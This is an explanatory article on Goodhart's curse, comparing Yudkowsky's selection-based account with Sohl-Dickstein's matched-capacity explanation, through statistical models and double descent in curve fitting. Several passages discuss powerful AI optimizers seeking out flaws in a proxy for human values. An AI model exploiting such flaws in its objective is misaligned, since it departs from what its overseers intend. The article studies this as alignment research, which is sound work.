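# Goodhart's Curse and Matched Capacity: When Optimizing a Measure Makes the Goal Worse

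## Goodhart's curse and the rival explanation from matched capacity

Goodhart's curse is the tendency of a strong optimizer pursuing an imperfect measure to choose options that the measure overrates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), coined the term by combining the names of Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, and the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect that appears whenever someone picks the best-looking of many options. In November 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* that the statistical effect explains why a measure drifts away from the thing people care about, but not why that thing often gets worse. He proposed that the worsening has a different cause, which involves a system's capacity relative to the difficulty of its task.

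Suppose a software company wants useful programs. Usefulness is hard to count, so the company pays its programmers by the line. Useful software is the goal, and the number of lines is the proxy, the measure the company rewards in place of the goal. IBM once paid programmers this way, according to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Longer programs probably do represent more work when pay doesn't depend on length, but a programmer paid by the line earns more by writing forty lines where ten would do.

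### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one way of adding up cash and deposits) that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, apparently worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted without a byline on a central banking blog, gives this history and calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper by the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart, in the volumes from its July 1975 conference in Sydney.

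Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less as everyone comes to expect it. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had discussed the law a year earlier in an essay on accountability. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, a Substack writer complains that Strathern's paraphrase turns a technical point into an aphorism, and that a central banker like Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general.

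Goodhart predicted that a correlation would break, and Strathern that a measure would stop being informative. Neither prediction implies that the goal gets worse, because a measure can become useless without any change in what it measured.

In Goodhart's setting, the collapse comes from people reacting to the target. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated past data and then publishes it. Later applicants can alter their own data at a cost, and they most alter whatever carries the largest weight in the formula. The predictions are then too high unless the statistician anticipates the manipulation. Correcting for it restores their accuracy, but applicants still bear the cost of manipulating and gain nothing by it.

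### How selection alone produces overestimates

Yudkowsky's curse can arise without anybody reacting, because picking the maximum is enough to cause it. Arbital builds up to it with an auction in which every bidder is honest. An item is worth exactly $10 to each of them. Each bids an estimate with some random error and is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, so any single bid is right on average. But the auctioneer takes the highest bid, which probably comes from someone who erred upward. With ten bidders who err independently, the winning bid stays at or below $10 only if all ten err downward, which has a one in 1,024 chance of happening.

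As with the bids, anyone who takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. This is the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows.

Yudkowsky extended the idea from random errors in an estimate to errors in the definition of a target. Suppose people hold values V and give an AI system a formal proxy for them, U. The discrepancy is U − V, the proxy minus the goal. According to the definition on Arbital, optimizing U "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat, because it searches for high values of U, and these are unusually common where U exceeds V. The curse should get worse as systems become more powerful, because they search through more options and can find smaller flaws in the definition of U.

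The same article includes the major caveat that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for when the curse applies. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, pointed out that if proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) and correlate positively, picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value, and will probably get a very high one. How hard one can safely select depends on how common extreme errors are, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues for errors independent of the goal.

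### A wider gap, a decline from the peak, and net harm

People use "Goodhart" for several outcomes, some much more serious than others. The programmers in the earlier example might pad their code with pointless comments, doubling the line count while the software works as well as before. Only the gap between proxy and goal has grown. Or the new pay scheme might first get idle programmers writing, so that the company receives more useful software until the padding makes the programs unwieldy and usefulness falls. The goal has then declined from its peak, though the company may still be better off than it was before it counted lines. The scheme does net harm if usefulness ends up lower than it would have been without the scheme.

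Showing a gap between the proxy and the goal requires measuring both at the same time, while showing a decline requires measurements of the goal over time. Showing net harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without the optimization, which is usually the hardest evidence to get.

A toy example in *Constructing Goodhart* shows the exact difference between decline and net harm. A person chooses two numbers, x and y, and wants the largest possible sum, subject to x² + y² = 2. The best choice is x = y = 1, for a sum of 2. But y is hard to measure, so she maximizes x alone and ends at x = √2 and y = 0, for a sum of about 1.41. If she started at the best point, her sum has fallen by about 0.59, which is net harm. If she started at x = 0 and y = √2, her sum rose from about 1.41 to 2 as she increased x, then fell back to about 1.41, so it declined from its peak but there was no net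 harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, and a strong one, under which it makes the goal worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) refine this distinction in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and they model harder optimization by considering only cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. They call the effect benign if the correlation between proxy and goal above the threshold falls to zero but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the expected goal stays stuck below its maximum, and strong if the expected goal falls to its minimum.

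In the benign case, the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed. If they are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, then among options that clear a very high threshold, the goal makes up about four fifths of the proxy's value and the discrepancy the remaining fifth. As the threshold rises, the discrepancy grows without limit, but the goal keeps improving too. So a growing discrepancy alone is not evidence that the goal is getting worse.

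To get their strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi have to assume that the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal depends on the goal. In their construction, large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is small, so selecting for a high proxy selects for a low goal. The earlier results they summarize assume that the discrepancy and the goal are independent, and those results include nothing worse than the weak outcome when the goal rarely takes extreme values.

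### Sohl-Dickstein's objection

Sohl-Dickstein came to the subject from overfitting, in which a machine-learning model does better on its training data than on new data. A researcher wants a model that labels new images correctly, but training on the test images would be cheating, so he trains it on a separate set. At first the model improves on both. Then training uses up what Sohl-Dickstein calls the "useable similarity" between proxy and goal, and accuracy on new images levels off while the fit to the training images keeps improving. With still more training, accuracy on new images often falls.

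He calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law: if people effectively optimize a measure, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". (Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" more narrowly, only for a goal that falls all the way to its minimum.) He also says the law means that the goal ends up much worse than if one had done nothing. That claim needs separate evidence, because the stages he describes involve only a decline from the peak, which need not leave the goal worse than it was at the start.

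In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein explains why he doesn't use an existing name. Overfitting strictly means that the proxy becomes better than the goal, which can happen while performance on the goal stays the same. He thinks Goodhart's curse comes closest, but says its definition includes a mechanism as well as a phenomenon, and that "the mechanism is incorrect". In a later footnote, he argues that the optimizer's curse explains why a search for high u finds an anomalously good u, and why the gap between u and the goal v grows large, but not why v would fall in absolute terms.

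The auction supports his point. The item is worth $10 whoever wins, so the winner overpays, but selection doesn't change the value of what she gets. Arbital's description of the curse also shifts slightly, from regions where U − V is high to "places where V is lower than U". V can be lower than an enormous U and still be large.

The objection goes too far, though, as a claim about selection in general. Arbital follows the auction with a case in which the bad options also have the noisiest estimates, so the highest estimate probably belongs to something bad. Selection can lower the goal if errors are largest where the goal is low, which is the same kind of link between error and goal that Majka and El-Mhamdi had to build in. The objection is still right that the optimizer's curse doesn't create this link, which has to come from the particular case.

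### Matched capacity

Sohl-Dickstein instead attributes extreme overfitting to too close a match between a system's capacity and the complexity of the proxy task. Capacity, which he also calls expressivity, is the range of functions or behaviours the system can produce.

A very weak system makes too little progress on the proxy to reach the point where the proxy and the goal diverge, so it has little opportunity to do damage. A system with just enough capacity to do well on the proxy can manage this only by doing "extreme things everywhere else", and the goal suffers because it depends on what happens everywhere else. A very strong system has capacity to spare, so it can satisfy the proxy without being pushed into extreme behaviour elsewhere. He illustrates this with curves fitted to ten data points, where the model with ten adjustable parameters swings wildly away from the data and the models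 with four and with 10,000 do not.

The sum of x and y shows that the last part of the claim depends on two assumptions. Suppose the proxy gives full marks at x = √2. If x² + y² can't exceed 2, full marks use the whole budget and leave y at zero. If the limit is 4, full marks leave room for y = √2, for a sum of about 2.83. This works only if the proxy has a ceiling, because if the reward kept rising with x, the larger budget would all go into x too. Something also has to steer the surplus into y, since full marks on x are compatible with any y that the budget allows, including zero. Training error has a suitable ceiling because it can't go below zero, but pay per line of code has none, and it is unclear what capacity "just sufficient" for such a proxy would mean.

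Matched capacity is separate from Goodhart's curse, which Yudkowsky defined as working through the optimizer's curse. Sohl-Dickstein proposes matched capacity as a rival explanation for why the goal itself gets worse. Both could operate in one system, with selection widening the gap between proxy and goal while a shortage of capacity makes the goal worse. But they differ on how harm changes with capability. On Yudkowsky's account, a more capable optimizer finds more flaws in the proxy, so the harm grows. If matched capacity causes the harm, it should peak near the match and fade as capability increases further.

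This is why Sohl-Dickstein can propose both restricting capacity and greatly increasing it as remedies for the same problem. He suggests versions of both for institutions, though he thinks blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals is a terrible idea. He adds that for a sufficiently strong AI system, the laws of physics might set the limits on capability, and the advice to add capacity "may offer no comfort".

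He presents this as one common mechanism among others, and describes the field's understanding as "both incomplete and actively changing". His claim is also vague about when capacity matches the task. His rule of thumb is that they roughly match when the number of parameters is within "a few orders of magnitude" of the number of training examples. With ten examples, three orders of magnitude more is 10,000 parameters, which is the size of the model he presents as large enough to avoid the problem. A range that wide could fit almost any single bad result. Better evidence would be results across many capacities, with performance on the goal worst somewhere in the middle and better on both sides.

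Anyone who offers a case in support of matched capacity therefore has to answer three questions. The first is how much capacity the system has and how complex the task behind its score is, because "match" is only a metaphor unless both are known. The second is whether the gap merely widens, the goal declines from its peak, or the result is net harm. If the gap only widens, the optimizer's curse is enough to explain it. The third is whether the goal recovers when capacity grows further and the proxy stays the same. If the goal kept falling, that would count against matched capacity, even if the earlier results fit it well.

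## Picking the option that scores highest on a noisy measure

To test whether selection alone can make a goal worse, suppose a number of options already exist, each with a fixed value on the goal, G. People can observe only a score, M = G + error, and they take the option with the highest score. Nobody games the measure, and choosing an option doesn't change it. If stricter selection still lowers G, then Sohl-Dickstein is wrong that selection explains only the gap.

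The answer turns out to depend on how common very large errors are, and on whether they occur mostly among bad options.

### The optimizer's curse as a theorem

Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when an analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average given the true values.

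*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if the estimates are unbiased, the average disappointment, meaning the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, can't be negative. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. B's true value is at least as high as C's, so the disappointment is at least C's estimate minus B's true value. C has the highest estimate, so this is at least B's estimate minus B's true value. That last difference averages zero, because B's estimate is unbiased and B's identity doesn't depend on the estimates.

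With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Shared errors cause less disappointment. If two estimates always err high or low together, choosing the higher one adds no bias.

Equally good options are the worst case, because choosing among them gains nothing. Suppose instead that three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then picks the best option 73% of the time, and her pick falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. (The original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) She still does better than if she had ignored the estimates, because even if every wrong choice were the worst option, the true value of her picks would average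 0.46, compared with 0 for picking at random.

The theorem is only about the gap between estimate and value, and it puts no limit on how good or bad the chosen option is.

### Normal errors

Sohl-Dickstein's objection holds in the textbook model, where the goal and the error are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances a and b. The score is their sum, so its variance is a + b. Its covariance with the goal is a, because the error is independent of the goal.

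Now let k = a/(a + b) and consider the quantity G − kM. Its covariance with M is a − k(a + b), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so learning M doesn't change the expected value of G − kM, which stays at zero. Therefore

E[G | M = m] = a/(a + b) × m.

Each extra point of score adds a fixed fraction of a point on the goal, on average. The fraction is never negative, but it is below one, so the overestimate grows with the score. If the goal and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten options has an average score of about 2.2, half from the goal and half from error. With a thousand options, the average top score is about 4.6, of which 2.3 comes from the goal. With a million, it is about 6.9, of which 3.4 comes from the goal. Searching through more options therefore improves the result on average, even though the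 score overestimates it by more.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to normally distributed errors that depend on the goal. If c is the covariance between goal and error, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is roughly (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps a + c positive. Without that assumption, the expected goal can fall as the score rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point.

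But a + c is also the covariance between the score and the goal across all options. If it is negative, even weak selection on the score lowers the goal on average. A proxy that helps under weak selection but harms under strong selection therefore can't occur in a jointly normal model and requires some other kind of error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only options scoring above a high threshold m survive. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least m − 1 to survive, and one worth 0 needs an error of at least m. Selection therefore favours good options only to the extent that an error of at least m − 1 is more likely than an error of at least m.

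With normal errors, this advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises, and the expected goal approaches 1. With exponential errors, the advantage stays constant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that in this case the expected goal increases and then levels off as the threshold rises. If the average error is 0.1, for example, it levels off at about 0.90.

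The goal falls when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a power law, and in the case they plot, the chance of an error above x is proportional to x to the power −2.5. With a threshold of 100, an option with a true value of 1 needs an error above 99 to pass, which is only about 2.5% more likely than the error above 100 needed by an option with a true value of 0. Good options therefore have almost no advantage, and the options that pass are close to a random sample of all the options.

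At first, though, selection works well. Most errors in this case are tiny, so an option that scores slightly above 1 is probably worth nearly 1. But an option that scores 2 must have an error of at least 1, and the expected goal value among options scoring above 2 is only about 0.64. Among options scoring above 10 it is 0.52, and as the threshold keeps rising it approaches 0.5, the average with no selection.

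This decline from the peak comes from selection alone, with errors unrelated to the goal. So Sohl-Dickstein's objection is too strong if he means that selection can't explain a fall in absolute terms. But selection can't cause net harm here, meaning it can't leave the expected goal below that of a random choice, however heavy the tail of the errors. If the error is independent of the goal, a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, because it needs a smaller error.

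El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate when the decline begins. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, it starts roughly when the selected fraction of options falls to the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this rule, even with a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can make the result worse. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold for goals that are themselves heavy-tailed. In one such case, the ratio is 1/256, but the decline begins only at about the top one in four million.

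With an unbounded goal, the outcome depends on how the tails of the goal and the error compare. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa prove this for independent errors in the series that includes *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. When goal and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a moderately large amount of each. When both have heavy tails, it most likely comes from one being enormous and the other ordinary. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the enormous part is almost always the error, and the expected goal returns to its average. If the goal has the heavier tail, selection keeps working. Thomas and Kwa call the return to average "catastrophic", by analogy with a machine-learning model that completely forgets an old task, but in their model it only removes the benefit of selecting.

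#### An unproved second rise

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations with log-normal errors, whose logarithms are normally distributed, the expected goal rises, falls, and then rises to a higher level than before as selection becomes stricter. They call this "double descent", after the pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows.

If the second rise were real, it would be the only sign in these models that a goal can recover under harder optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang couldn't prove it, and they warn that the results were sometimes noisy because the computation involves very small probabilities. A second method of computing the curve gave similar results. With smaller errors, the goal never fell and only rose more slowly for a while. With larger errors, both the pattern and the numerical problems looked more pronounced.

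The second rise is probably a numerical artefact. The advantage of good options depends on the error's hazard rate, the chance that an error that has reached a given size is barely larger than that. For a log-normal distribution, this rate rises to a single peak and then falls, which suggests that the expected goal also rises once and falls once. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last. Once the threshold is high enough, a log-normal error of m − 1 is hardly more likely than one of m, just as with a power law, so the expected goal must return to 0.5.

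### Larger errors on worse options

Net harm requires a link between the error and the goal, as in Arbital's example, where the bad options have noisier estimates. Five of the ten actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is unbiased.

The best estimate among the good actions is usually around 12. Any of the five bad actions beats that if its error exceeds about 32, which is only a third of a standard deviation, so a bad action has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. The winning estimate averages about 99, but the expected result of choosing that action is about −17, which is worse than the −5 expected from choosing at random.

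The outcome depends heavily on the number of options. Each row of the table has equal numbers of the two kinds of option, so a random choice is always worth −5 on average.

| Actions of each kind | Chance that a good action wins | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 39% | −8.4 |
| 5 | 10% | −17.1 |
| 10 | 1% | −19.7 |

With one action of each kind, picking the action with the highest estimate beats choosing at random. With two of each, it does worse than random, and with ten of each, the result is close to −20, the value of a bad action. Searching over more actions does more harm, as Yudkowsky's account predicts, and adding still more in the same proportions doesn't undo it.

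A careful analyst might notice that the bad actions in this example have much noisier estimates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case that is harder to detect. The goal can take arbitrarily low values, and the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. The only difference is that extreme errors are somewhat more common where the goal is lower. The expected goal still falls without limit as the threshold rises.

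However, the expected goal falls extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the threshold's logarithm. By that approximation, lowering it from an average of −1 to about −10 takes a threshold around 10^43 times the standard deviation of the error. The theorem proves that selection can cause unlimited harm, but the example doesn't show how much harm a realistic search would do.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, large errors occur mostly where the goal is small, and the expected goal falls much faster as the threshold rises. The goal in this case averages 1 and can't go below zero. Doubling a high threshold cuts its expected value to about a quarter if the error has a power-law exponent of 3, and to about a sixteenth if the exponent is 5, even though the larger exponent gives the error a lighter tail. So a lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on the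 goal.

Smaller errors aren't always safer either. In a counterexample from Thomas and Kwa's series, the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. Stricter selection then raises the expected goal without limit. But if options whose goal lies outside the range from −1 to 1 have no error, the highest scores come almost entirely from options inside that range, because only those can get large positive errors. The expected goal then can't climb much past 1, however strict the selection.

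#### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system in which the error comes from a mistaken assumption. An algorithm recommends content to a user, who replies that she wants more or less of some quality. Her underlying taste is fixed, but her current preference also drifts toward what she has already seen. The designer picks a step size, which controls how sharply the recommendations respond to her replies. The proxy and the goal both measure her satisfaction over 100 rounds with the same formula, but the proxy gives her underlying taste ten times too much weight and so understates the drift.

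Across the 100,000 step sizes tried, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which would normally count as good. The step size with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best step size for the goal scored 56,539 on it.

This is a very large loss compared with the best available setting, but showing net harm would require a comparison with an average setting. Much of the contrast also comes from the satisfaction formula, which gives up to 100,000 points for a single exact match and only about 100 for missing by 0.1, so one lucky round could account for most of the difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say the example isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. It does show that we can infer little about the top-scoring setting from a respectable correlation across all settings.

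### A correlation that breaks at the edge

Selection can also fail without random error. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post he has since replaced with an updated version, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes ordinary noise, a correlation that breaks down at extreme values, and an adversary who deliberately makes high scores coincide with bad outcomes. The programmer who pads his code is an adversary in this sense, but the breakdown at extreme values can happen even if nobody games the measure.

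In his simplest example, the proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely. The goal equals the proxy, except that it is zero when the proxy is 1,000. The average goal is 499. Someone who draws ten options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy gets an average goal of about 900. With a thousand draws, she will probably find the bad option, and the average falls to about 370. With 5,000 draws, it is about 7. Drawing more options helps a great deal at first, but eventually does much worse than picking one at random, because the bad option has the highest proxy and is almost certain to be drawn.

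In a second example, which Garrabrant considers more realistic, the proxy and goal are positively correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large disc are possible. At first, drawing more points and picking the one with the highest proxy value improves both proxy and goal. With enough draws, some points lie at the disc's edge, and the one with the highest proxy value has a goal value near zero, because the disc now determines the outcome instead of the correlation. Zero is also the average goal value, so the goal has fallen from its peak but is no worse than average.

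Selection comes closest to Sohl-Dickstein's idea here, because the damage happens where a high score uses up everything available. For a fixed number of draws, a big enough disc removes the problem, since the draws never reach the edge. But if the number of draws keeps growing too, the selected point eventually reaches the new edge, and the goal is near zero again.

### Adjusting the estimates before choosing

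Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy for the optimizer's curse. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how good she expects the options to be before she sees any estimates. She combines this with each estimate, giving less weight to the noisier ones, and picks the option with the highest revised value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes passages that describe this as treating the estimates "as uncertain". If the prior and the error variances are right, each revised value is correct on average given the estimates she has seen, so picking the highest one causes no systematic disappointment.

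The remedy works very well on the ten actions. Their true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the analyst uses a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation and knows how noisy each estimate is. For an estimate with error variance s², she moves from −5 toward the estimate by the fraction 225/(225 + s²), which is 98% for the good actions and about 2% for the bad ones. A bad action with an estimate of 100 gets a revised value of about −3, while a good action with an estimate of 12 stays close to 12. To have the highest revised value, a bad action would need an estimate of about 770, almost eight standard deviations above its true value, so the analyst gets a result of 10 practically every time.

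This correction depends on her knowing how noisy each estimate is. If she wrongly believes that all ten are equally noisy, she shrinks them all by the same fraction. This lowers her estimate for the winner but doesn't change the ranking, so her expected result is still −17. If she realizes that the estimates for the bad actions are noisier but puts the standard deviation of their noise at 20 instead of 100, her expected result is still about −14.

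Ben-Haim objects to the method by asking where these probability distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is to estimate the prior from the whole collection of estimates, as hierarchical Bayesian methods do. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, places Smith and Winkler's paper in this tradition. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a version that can shrink some experimental results more than others. But its formula requires an estimate of each experiment's error variance, so it doesn't help an analyst whose estimate of that variance is badly wrong.

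Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty for powerful optimizers. A search over enough options tends to find those for which the prior or the variance estimates are wrong. Correcting the raw score produces a better proxy, but the optimizer then selects for the errors that remain in it.

Averaging several measures with independent errors reduces the overall variance, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average's tail is as heavy as the heaviest tail among the measures. Instead of a plain average, they suggest robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

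### Conditions for the curse

These results largely supply the conditions for Goodhart's curse that Yudkowsky admitted were missing, for additive errors that are independent of the goal. Errors with tails lighter than exponential let the goal keep improving, but heavy-tailed errors can return the goal to its average if the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter. No errors of this kind make the goal worse than a random choice would.

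No comparable classification exists for dependent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze one normal case and one heavy-tailed case, and they leave open the case of heavy-tailed goals. Thomas and Kwa describe two assumptions in their own model as very strong. One is independence, and the other is that optimization works like filtering existing options by score, which may be a poor description of training a neural network.

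Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't characterize the gap between what they intend and what they train for, so can't tell in advance where further optimization will start to backfire. They add that the strong form of Goodhart's law is "plausibly" the default, and call for a limit on optimization. The uncertainty about the breaking point follows from the mathematics, since locating it requires knowing how large the rarest errors are and which options have them, and an ordinary sample contains few such errors. But the theorems don't support the claim about the default, because they establish only that favourable and unfavourable kinds of error both exist, not how often either occurs in practice.

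None of these models includes capacity in Sohl-Dickstein's sense. They vary how many options the optimizer examines or how high it sets the threshold, and in the harmful cases that have proofs, optimizing harder never restores the goal. Selection could produce a recovery if the relation between proxy and goal allowed one. Suppose Garrabrant's proxy ran up to 1,999 and the goal started again from zero when the proxy reached 1,000. An optimizer able to reach only 1,000 would get nothing, and one able to reach 1,999 would get 999. But someone has to build that recovery into the example, whereas Sohl-Dickstein expects one to appear regularly when capacity grows well past what the proxy requires.

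## Fitting a curve to ten data points

In Sohl-Dickstein's curve-fitting example, three models learn to predict an output y from an input x using ten data points. The four-parameter model can't pass through all ten points, but its curve is smooth and stays close to them. The 10,000-parameter model fits a smooth curve through every point. The ten-parameter model's curve also passes through every point, but it swings far from the data between them, so its predictions for a new x would be extremely poor.

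The proxy is the squared error on the ten points, and the goal is a small error at new values of x. Capacity is the number of parameters, and the difficulty of the proxy task is the number of points the curve has to hit, so "match" has a clear meaning here. The proxy stays the same while capacity grows, as the matched-capacity explanation requires. The result from three curves and one set of points could be a fluke, or could depend on choices unrelated to capacity, but the mathematics is simple enough to check.

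All three are linear random-feature models. A feature is a fixed function of x, such as a wave whose frequency the researcher picks at random before training. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts only the weights. The curve can bend as much as the features do, but the prediction is linear in the weights, so training is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training points.

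### One data point and one parameter

The smallest case of matched capacity has one data point and one parameter. Suppose the truth is y = x, and the model predicts w times x, so the correct weight is 1. The only observation is at x = 0.01, where y should be 0.01, but a measurement error of 0.1 makes it 0.11. The only weight that fits this point exactly is 11, so at x = 1 the model predicts 11 instead of 1. Fitting the point divides the measurement error of 0.1 by 0.01, which produces the error of 10.

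A second observation corrects most of the error. If it is at x = 1 and has a value of 0.9, least squares gives a weight of about 0.90. No single weight can fit both points, and the second has far more influence because its x is a hundred times larger. With many more points than parameters, the errors in different points also partly cancel.

A second parameter helps in a different way. If we return to the single observation and add a feature that happens to equal 1 there, any pair of weights fits exactly when 0.01 times the first plus the second equals 0.11. The pair (11, 0) still fits, and so does (1000, −9.89), which is far worse. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is about (0.001, 0.11). The weight on x falls from 11 to about 0.001 because the new feature accounts for nearly all of the observation. But the correct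 weight on x was 1, so the model has also missed almost all of the real relationship.

The extra parameter only made a mild solution available, and the minimum-norm rule selected it. In Sohl-Dickstein's example, this rule determines how the model uses its surplus capacity. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) uses the term inductive bias for whatever selects a smooth solution among the many exact ones.

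*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces training error, finds the minimum-norm solution without an explicit rule if all the weights start at zero. Each nudge is a combination of the training points' feature vectors, so the weights move only in directions that the training data contain. Anything the starting weights contained in other directions remains after training. Suppose 10,000 independent features each have variance 1, and the weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. After a perfect fit to ten points, the leftover starting weights alone add 9,990 to the average squared error on new data. So a huge model with a bad starting point can predict new data as poorly as a matched one.

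Gradient descent on this example also produces the pattern Sohl-Dickstein describes in training, where the goal first improves and then gets worse. Suppose the weight in the one-parameter model starts at zero, and each step adds 0.01 times the remaining training error. After about 950 steps the weight reaches 1, the correct value. But the training error has only fallen from 0.11 to 0.10, so the weight keeps growing toward 11. The proxy improves at every step, while the squared error at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs toward 100. This is net harm, because the goal ends far worse than it started.

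### Why the damage peaks at the threshold

The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit all its training data exactly. In linear regression, the number of parameters, p, equals the number of data points, n, at this threshold. Sohl-Dickstein's data has ten points, so the threshold is ten parameters.

With several features, what matters is no longer the size of one x but how much the training data vary in each direction. A singular value decomposition splits the table of training features into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures this variation. Schaeffer and colleagues write the prediction error below the threshold as a sum over these directions:

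error = sum over r of (1/σ_r) × (x_new · v_r) × (u_r · e).

Here σ_r is the singular value of direction r. The second factor is how far the new input extends in that direction, and the third is how much of the training errors e the fit attributes to it. With one data point at 0.01, an error of 0.1 and a new input of 1, this gives 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10, as before. Above the threshold, the formula has the same sum plus another term for whatever the training data doesn't determine.

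Very small singular values are therefore dangerous, and they are most likely to occur at the threshold. With ten features, nine training points leave one direction in which the data don't vary. Everything the model learns about that direction comes from the tenth point. If the features are independent standard normal numbers, the tenth point's extent in that direction is a single standard normal number, which lies within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. With 10,000 features, the first nine points leave 9,991 such directions, and the tenth point's total extent across them is about 100, so it is almost never close to zero.

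The problem comes from directions in which the data vary only slightly. A singular value of exactly zero would be harmless, because the minimum-norm rule gives no weight to a direction in which the data don't vary. With fewer than ten features, the first nine points have usually covered every direction already, and the tenth adds information about each.

### The exact error with Gaussian features

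Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculate the average squared error on new data exactly, for any number of data points and parameters. Their features are independent standard normal variables, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise. The model uses p of the features and ignores the others. Let S be the signal in the features it uses, meaning the sum of their squared true weights. Let R be the noise variance plus the signal in the features it ignores, since these look like noise to the model. The average squared error is then

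- R × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p is at most n − 2,
- infinite if p is n − 1, n or n + 1,
- S × (1 − n/p) + R × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p is at least n + 2.

The fraction that multiplies R, apart from the 1, is a noise multiplier that measures how much the fit adds to the noise no model could avoid.

The multiplier above the threshold depends on the part of each training point's feature vector that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 feature vectors. An error in a training point adds the error's variance, divided by the squared length of this part, to the error on new data. The squared length is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and the average of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). If the sum has only one or two terms, it is close to zero so often that the average reciprocal is infinite. Adding up the contributions of the n points gives a multiplier of n/(p − n − 1). Below the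 threshold, the same argument with features and data points exchanged gives p/(n − p − 1).

For ten data points, the multiplier is 0.8 with four parameters, 8 with eight, infinite with nine to eleven, 10 with twelve, and 0.001 with 10,000. The infinite values are averages over possible data sets, and any particular fit has a finite error. With ten parameters, the multiplier exceeds 30 in about half of all data sets, and in rare ones it is large enough to make the average infinite.

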